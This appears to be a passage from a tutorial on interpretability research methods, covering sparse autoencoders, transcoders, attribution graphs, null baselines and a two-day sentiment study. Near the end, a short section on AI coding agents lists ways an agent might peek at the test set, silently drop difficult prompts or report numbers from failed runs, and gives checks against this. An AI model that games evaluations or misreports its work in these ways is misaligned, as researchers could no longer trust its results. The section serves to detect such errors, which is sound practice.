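Two SAEs can also learn different latents when only their random starting weights differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. Low overlap would be expected if the model has many more features than the SAE has latents. If each run picked 100,000 of a million equally useful features at random, any two runs would share about 10% of them. Low overlap could also mean that the same activations can be divided up in many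 equally good ways. In either case, the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0, so a newcomer can measure how many latents reappear across seeds without training anything. You can match each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity, then calculate the share of matches above a threshold such as 0.7. Repeating this with random vectors in place of the second SAE gives a null baseline. A latent that reappears across seeds is a better starting point for a project than one that doesn't.

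### Scores that a random model can match

Each layer has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers rely on language models to write and score the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

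A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE. It was then shown the label and some texts with marked tokens, and judged whether the marks showed where the latent was active. Latents from the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B had similar AUROC scores. In a control where every token got a new random embedding each time it appeared, the scores were near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random models, but their models had only one layer.

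As with probes, a random network can produce good results because it preserves information about the input words. For example, an SAE trained on one can learn a latent for "dog", which a language model can label "the word dog", and that label will predict the latent's activations perfectly.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

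where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *v*. A latent that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but not in the random ones, where latents tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. So the trained models did have something more abstract for the SAEs to find, but the usual scores missed it. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control with inconsistent embeddings had high entropy too.

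In a small project, a latent's entropy is worth reporting next to its label score. If a latent labeled "animals" gets 95% of its activation from "dog", the broader label isn't yet justified.

### Do latents beat simpler methods?

In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simple baselines on tasks with measurable outcomes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompts. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team decided to deprioritize basic SAE research, though it later released Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for others.

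In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They looked especially at conditions where SAEs might help, such as few examples, noisy labels and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but a practitioner has to choose a method before seeing the test score. When the researchers used validation data to choose among several ordinary methods, adding SAE probes to the options brought no consistent improvement.

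In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. The detection test included near misses, such as the same word used in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

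| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the SAE's poor detection result comes from choosing the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the latent that best separated the training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only as good as counting words. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, so a latent that fires on a concept may not make the model produce it.

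In their 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen focus on the labels. Neuronpedia's labels come from a language model that reads a latent's top examples, and Wu and colleagues had already noted that these labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from the question site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the latent fired, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept 50 latent-tag pairs per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair.

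On Gemma 2 9B, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline for several forums, but as a group they steered less well than prompting. The improvement remained without the part of the selection that measures a latent's effect on the output. Very sparse SAEs had no clear advantage over denser ones.

The reply shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. It doesn't show that SAEs match fine-tuning on the same concepts, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, while LoRA's reference score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and consider it useful in research, where it can confirm a label.

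All these tests specify the concept in advance, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples, as Peng and colleagues point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). If you want to detect French, you can collect French texts and train a probe. If you only know that a model gives worse answers to some customers, you can't label the cause yet. Comparing latents on the good and bad answers might reveal a pattern nobody had thought to check, such as "message written in the third person".

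That division of labour is reasonable and fits the negative results. But the comparison may involve 262,000 latents, and some will differ between any two small sets of texts by chance. Picking candidates on half of the data and testing them on the other half guards against this. Once you have named the concept a candidate represents, difference of means or a probe will usually detect it better than the original latent.

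### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, not how the model gets from one point to the next. The MLP in between can combine several latents through thousands of neurons. A transcoder replaces that step. It receives the MLP's input *x* and learns to predict the MLP's output *y* with a few active latents:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \text{error}=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2$$

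Like a neuron, each latent now responds to a particular input and writes a particular output. The Gemma Scope 2 versions optionally add a term $W_{\text{skip}}x$, which handles the roughly linear part of the MLP. McDougall and colleagues found that this term lowered the reconstruction error, and Google DeepMind recommends it for circuit analysis.

The payoff is that connections between latents become simple multiplications. If the attention weights and normalisation factors stay at their values from one run, the direct effect of latent *s* on the input of a later latent *t* at the same position is

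$$f_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

where $d_s$ is the output direction of *s* and $e_t$ the input direction of *t*, with the normalisation factor included. For latents at different positions, the output also passes through the matrices of the attention heads that connect them. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of the "Texas" latent.

Ordinary transcoders often need a similar latent in each of several layers to represent one feature. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which gives shorter explanations. Cross-layer transcoders need a lot of compute, so Gemma Scope 2 provides them only for its two smallest models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists others for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to its title, many transcoder latents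 are "neurons in disguise", so before treating a latent as a new finding, it helps to check whether a single neuron in the same layer has nearly the same activations.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

An attribution graph shows how latents contribute to one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The papers' best-known prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model continues with "Austin". The model could produce this answer in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together.

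The same experiment works in a browser. Neuronpedia has a page for generating graphs and uses the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B as its example. After you enter the prompt, the site runs the model, replaces its MLPs with transcoders and works backwards from "Austin". Each node is an input token, an active latent, an output token or a reconstruction error. Each edge is a contribution like the one calculated above. For example, an input of 3.0 to a "Texas" latent might break down as follows:

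| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" latents | +2.0 |
| "State" latents | +0.5 |
| Token embeddings | +0.3 |
| Reconstruction errors | +0.6 |
| Bias | −0.4 |

A full graph can have thousands of nodes, so the software removes those with little influence on the answer. The remaining nodes include many latents with overlapping meanings, which the researcher then groups by hand. Three latents whose examples concern Texan cities, Texan law and the word "Texas" can go into one "Texas" group if they also have similar connections. Lindsey and colleagues made groups for "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas", one that promotes the names of capitals, and one that promotes "Austin". They found a two-step path through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes.

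The graph is a hypothesis until interventions on the original model confirm it. It's best to write down the groups and the expected results first:

| Intervention | Expected result if the model goes through Texas |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Texas" group | "Austin" becomes less likely |
| Suppress the "say a capital" group | Other words related to Texas gain on "Austin" |
| Suppress "Texas" and add "California" | The answer changes to "Sacramento" |
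| Suppress an unrelated group of similar strength | Little change |

The California latents can come from a second graph, for the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of latent swap in Claude, the answer changed to Sacramento. Suppressing important latents could break the model in many ways, but damage alone is unlikely to produce the capital of another state, so the swap is the most informative test. If Gemma 2 2B still answers "Austin", the shortcut may be producing the answer, or the group may be missing some latents.

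If the same group represents Texas in general, replacing it with the California group should also change the answers to other questions, such as what the state's largest city is.

### What a graph leaves out

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". For some tasks, why heads attend where they do is most of the explanation. In GPT-2's circuit for the name task, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph for this task could show "Mary" being copied to the output without showing how the model avoided "John". Neuronpedia now hosts a project from Fudan University that adds interpretable attention to circuit tracing, and a separate tool for browsing attention heads.

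Reconstruction errors are the other large gap. The software adds the errors back so that the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt, but an error node has no label and no examples to read. If half of the influence on "Austin" comes from error nodes, the path through Texas explains at most the other half. Without these corrections, the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues had the same most likely next token as the original model only about half the time, even with their largest cross-layer transcoder.

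An attribution graph also describes only one prompt. Removing weak nodes can hide a mechanism made of many small contributions. Inactive latents don't appear, although the answer may depend on their being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a confusing first graph doesn't necessarily mean a beginner has made a mistake.

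Automatic labels save time in reading a graph, but in 2026 they aren't reliable enough to replace these checks. The scores for Gemma Scope 2's labels, for example, measure how well a label predicts which texts activate the latent, and are only weak evidence of how the latent affects the output. A latent near the end of the Dallas graph may fire on many kinds of text that come before a place name, so its top examples could look like a jumble of prepositions. The tokens it promotes might be "Austin", "Houston" and "Dallas", which would make its role obvious. Every node that matters to an explanation should therefore have two labels, one for what activates it and one for what it promotes, and the interventions should test the second.

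## Combining the methods in a two-day study

Probing, patching and ablation each leave open a question that one of the others can test. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used all three in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) to study how GPT-2 and Pythia models represent sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. Their most surprising result was that the models store sentiment at commas. They first noticed this while exploring, then tested it separately.

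### One direction, five methods

The training prompts had the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with both words positive or both negative. The researchers used five methods to compute a sentiment direction from the activations at the adjective. Only difference of means, logistic regression and DAS used the sentiment labels. The other two methods were PCA and k-means, which splits the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres.

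In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The similarity between a random direction and any of the five was at most 0.024. The researchers had picked adjectives that differ mainly in sentiment, so even a method that uses no labels would tend to find a sentiment direction, which makes the agreement less impressive.

Patching was a harder test. The researchers took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and copied only the activation's strength along the direction *u* from one run to the other:

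$$a \leftarrow a + \big((a_{\text{other}}-a)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

They did this in Pythia-1.4B, both on the training template with new adjectives and on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews that people have rated. An effect of 100% means the logit difference moved all the way to its value for the other text.

| Direction | Effect on template | Effect on real reviews | Answers flipped on real reviews |
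|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Each figure is for the best layer, and picking the best layer usually inflates results. The inflation must be small here, because the random direction was also tested at its best layer and still had no effect. DAS trains its direction to maximise this effect, so its lead on the template means little. Its lead on real reviews is more interesting, but Makelov and colleagues found that trained directions can produce illusions, so the 27.5% from difference of means is the safer figure to quote.

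### From adjectives to commas

Some heads in GPT-2 small used the simplest mechanism, attending directly from the last token to the adjective and the verb. Heads 7.1 and 7.5 instead copied sentiment to the second "movie", and head 8.5 read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, because the model collects sentiment at a word that has none of its own.

They then gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person hates parties, another loves them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ended with a phrase such as "John feels very", and the researchers compared the logits of "excited" and "nervous". Several important heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". To measure what the commas contributed, they swapped the heads' value vectors between stories with opposite preferences. Swapping the vectors for the whole phrase lowered the logit difference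 by 75%. Swapping only those for the words before the comma lowered it by 38%, and swapping only those for the commas lowered it by 37%.

They kept the attention weights fixed during the swap because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas. The result therefore measures how much information the commas hold, not how badly the model would do without them.

The last test used real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62% and the logit difference by 71%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82% and the logit difference by 18%. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

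The paper concludes that nearly half of the direction's effect depends on commas. This is true for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but for the logit difference the share is only about a quarter (18 of 71). The abstract gives the accuracy losses as 76% and 36% because it divides them by the 50 points between chance and perfect accuracy. Reporting both accuracy and logit difference in a write-up avoids confusion about how much of the effect depends on commas.

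### A plan for sixteen hours

One person can repeat the core of the study in two days. GPT-2 small is enough for most of it, and Pythia-2.8B needs about 5.6 GB of memory at 2 bytes per parameter, so it fits on a free GPU.

| Hours | Work | Expected plot | When to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that GPT-2 small prefers words like "great" after positive prompts and "terrible" after negative ones | Two separate humps of logit differences | Fewer than 80% correct: change the prompt or the model |
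| 2–3 | Explore: patch the stream by layer and position, look at attention | The effect moves from the adjective and verb to later tokens | Nothing learned in two hours: try another approach |
| 4 | Write down predictions, set aside test words and templates | None | No prediction could fail: narrow the question |
| 5–6 | Compute the direction in four ways and classify new words | Accuracy by layer | Chance on new templates at every layer: the direction is tied to the old template |
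| 7–8 | Repeat on untrained copies and shuffled labels | Null scores with the real score marked | The real score lies among the null scores |
| 9–10 | Patch along the direction, layer by layer | A peak in the middle layers, with the random direction flat | Only the full activation has an effect: write up a negative result |
| 11–12 | Remove the direction everywhere, then only at the second "movie" | Bars with intervals | A control direction does as much damage |
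| 13–14 | Repeat on Pythia-2.8B and swap the commas | The same curves for both models | The models disagree: limit the claim to one |
| 15–16 | Run the reserved test set once and write up | Final effects with intervals | Time is up |

The new templates in hours 5 and 6 help distinguish the layers, nearly all of which would look equally good on the original template alone. In the published results for GPT-2 small, the k-means direction classified new adjectives and verbs in the original template perfectly from layer 1 to layer 9. On adverbs in a different template ("The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very"), its accuracy was 50% at the embedding, 84% at layer 6 and 32% at the end of the model.

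Nanda, who mentored the sentiment project, advises newcomers to spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, for practice rather than originality. He thinks exploration often takes up more than half of a project and doesn't need a plan, but he suggests switching to another approach if two hours have taught you nothing. After two or three dead ends, he thinks it's fine to pick another problem. For bigger projects, he recommends deciding every one or two weeks whether to continue, and moving to a new project by default.

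Hours 2 and 3 are unplanned for this reason. Hour 4 then separates looking for an idea from testing it, and the comma result came about the same way. An idea from the exploration needs to be tested on new prompts, because results on the prompts that suggested it will nearly always support it.

### Predictions, intervals and the cost of searching

A useful prediction contains numbers, such as "removing the direction at the second 'movie' will lower the logit difference by at least 10%, and removing it at 'Conclusion' by less than 3%". Saving it in a dated file before running the test makes it harder to reinterpret a miss as a success.

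The final effects need confidence intervals, and the sample size for these is the number of independent items. Suppose patching has an average effect of 0.70 across 30 test adjectives, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√30 ≈ 0.055, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.81. Combining each adjective with eight verbs gives 240 prompts, and treating these as independent would shrink the interval to 0.66–0.74. If most of the variation comes from the adjectives, this interval is far too narrow. Resampling whole adjectives, with all their prompts, accounts for the dependence between prompts that share an adjective.

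Searching through many components has a cost that an interval for the winner doesn't include. Say you train a probe on each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and test it on 200 examples, half of them positive. If no head contains any information, each probe scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200) ≈ 3.5 points. The best of 144 independent draws is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, or 59%. A simulation confirms this:

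```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
best = rng.binomial(200, 0.5, size=(10_000, 144)).max(axis=1) / 200
print(best.mean())        # about 0.59
```

A single probe chosen in advance would reach 59% by chance less than 1% of the time, so that score can be good evidence for such a probe, but not for the best of 144. To keep the risk of any false positive among the 144 below 5%, a probe has to get at least 125 of the 200 right, or 62.5%.

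This threshold is usually too strict because real heads aren't independent. You can get a better one by shuffling the labels, refitting all 144 probes, recording the best score, and repeating this a few hundred times. Testing the winning head on 200 new examples is simpler, and a head that won by chance should score about 50% on them. Choosing among layers, token positions and steering strengths is also part of the search.

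### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that some brain regions predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

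In one experiment, linear probes classified the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences better than chance at every layer of BERT, using activations averaged over each sentence. But when the experimenters repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the results from the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those of the copies at any layer. Probes can detect sentiment in a random network because its activations still preserve information about the input words, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

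The test behind this comparison works for any score. With *B* random copies, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{copies that score at least as high as the trained model}\}}{B+1}$$

With twenty copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below 0.05, and reaching it requires all twenty to score lower than the trained model. If the trained model's reported score comes from its best layer, each copy's score should come from that copy's own best layer.

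This problem affects the two-day study less because the study tests on new adjectives. In a random network, the vector for "superb" is unrelated to the vector for "splendid", so a direction fitted to one set of adjectives should do no better than chance on another. Patching also helps, because an untrained model doesn't prefer "great" after positive prompts, so a patch has no preference to restore.

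A stricter null keeps the trained word embeddings and randomises only the layers after them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried this on Pythia-160M with the world-places data from Gurnee and Tegmark. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was clear by the final layers. Much of this small model's "map" was in its word embeddings. Sentiment needs the same check, because the k-means direction in GPT-2 small already separated new adjectives perfectly at the embedding layer.

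### Several explanations for one network

A result can beat every null and still have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of the network each reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and several assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted any given part. Two different algorithms also scored perfectly on an intervention test, each at several places in the network.

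XOR has only four possible inputs, so it's easier to match perfectly than a language task, but a language model has far more parts to choose from. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that lets researchers predict and control behaviour may be good enough.

More varied interventions can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the model's normal behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of an OR circuit in which A and B both copy the input, so either one alone explains that behaviour perfectly. The two explanations are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if you set A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, whereas the explanation with only B predicts 0.

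In GPT-2 small, sentiment reaches the last token by two routes, one directly from the adjective and verb and one through the second "movie" in the prompt. Someone who patches only one route could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism. Patching each route separately and then both together shows how much they overlap. If the experiments can't distinguish two explanations, the write-up should give both.

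### What the formal bounds cover

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied whether sparse autoencoders and transcoders give the same explanation for a sentence and its paraphrase. They compared the 20 most active latents before and after a rewording. The score is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged over layers:

| Dictionary | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Rewritten by a language model |
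|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

A score of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 latents stayed, and 0.13 that fewer than five did. The paraphrases were adversarial, so the scores show how far the overlap can fall. A drop in overlap isn't always a flaw in the dictionary, because GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful dictionary should reflect such a change.

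The formal part of the paper bounds the dictionary's error over a whole set of inputs. For an SAE, it looks for the smallest δ such that no entry of the reconstruction is off by more than δ:

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the set}$$

Verification software proves an upper limit for δ, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower limit. Both limits were larger in later layers of GPT-2. Retraining an SAE with the upper limit in its objective cut that limit by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay active.

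These results depend on how Ladner and Althoff built the sets. For each word, the input set contains every mixture of its synonyms' embeddings, including points that no real text produces. At later layers, they built the set around sampled activations instead of following the input set through the model. Their guarantees therefore apply to one layer at a time, mostly in GPT-2, and they acknowledge the sets are still too small to certify a whole model.

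The paper concerns only SAEs and transcoders, so it has no direct bearing on a sentiment direction or a patching result. Despite its title, it also doesn't prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible. You can still easily adapt its paraphrase test by rewording fifty reviews and counting how often the activation's strength along the sentiment direction changes sign.

### Judging the finished study

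Barez and colleagues propose judging every interpretability claim on five dimensions, because studies tend to report the measures on which their own method does well. Applied to the sentiment study, they look like this:

| Dimension | Question | Evidence or test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do estimated effects match measured ones? | Compare attribution patching with real patches |
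| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | In GPT-2 small's circuit, patching the direction flipped 58% of answers, and patching everything flipped 97% |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and wording? | The five methods gave similar directions |
| Causal validity | Is the component necessary, sufficient and specific? | Removing the direction cut the logit difference by 71% |
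| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model? | Have a colleague guess its answers with and without the explanation |

Random directions are too weak a control to test specificity. Barez and colleagues score specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing the sentiment direction lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on reviews and by 0.1 each on the has/have test and the name task, the score is 2.0/2.2 ≈ 0.91. With ten such controls it would be 2.0/3.0 ≈ 0.67, although the direction is no less specific. Listing the individual effects is therefore better.

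The framework is intended as a starting point, and its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Testing all five dimensions is expensive, especially with human participants. Stability and causal validity are the most realistic dimensions to test in two days.

### Using an AI coding agent

An AI agent can write most of the code for this study. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to implement their idea, run the experiments and edit the text. They checked the work by hand and also used unit tests for the code and a proof checker for the mathematics.

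There is less evidence on how well agents judge their own results. The auditing agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in 2026 did better with natural language autoencoders, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves and could check the agents' answers. In the sentiment study, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so an agent that audits well may still draw the wrong conclusion from a patching plot.

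An agent can make the usual set-up errors, such as a hook that changes nothing or an answer token without its leading space. Three others are harder to notice:

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent picks the layer on the test set | Keep the test set in a file the agent can't open |
| Prompts that cause trouble disappear from the data | Count the prompts before and after each step |
| The report contains numbers from a run that failed | Rerun the code from an empty folder |

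You can also run a dead-salmon test on the agent by giving it two copies of the project, one with the trained model and one with random weights, without saying which is which. If it describes a convincing sentiment mechanism in both, its written conclusions aren't evidence, even if its code is correct.

### Writing up a negative result

Nanda values a well-analysed negative result much more than a poorly supported positive one. If patching along your sentiment direction has no clear effect on new templates, the model may not use the direction, the code may be broken, or the test may have been too small to detect an effect. You can rule out many kinds of broken code if patching the full activation at the same layer and position restores the answer. The interval around the average effect shows whether the test was large enough. An interval from −2% to 4% means any average effect on those templates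 is probably small. If it runs from −20% to 30%, the direction could still matter a good deal, and the next step is to collect more words.
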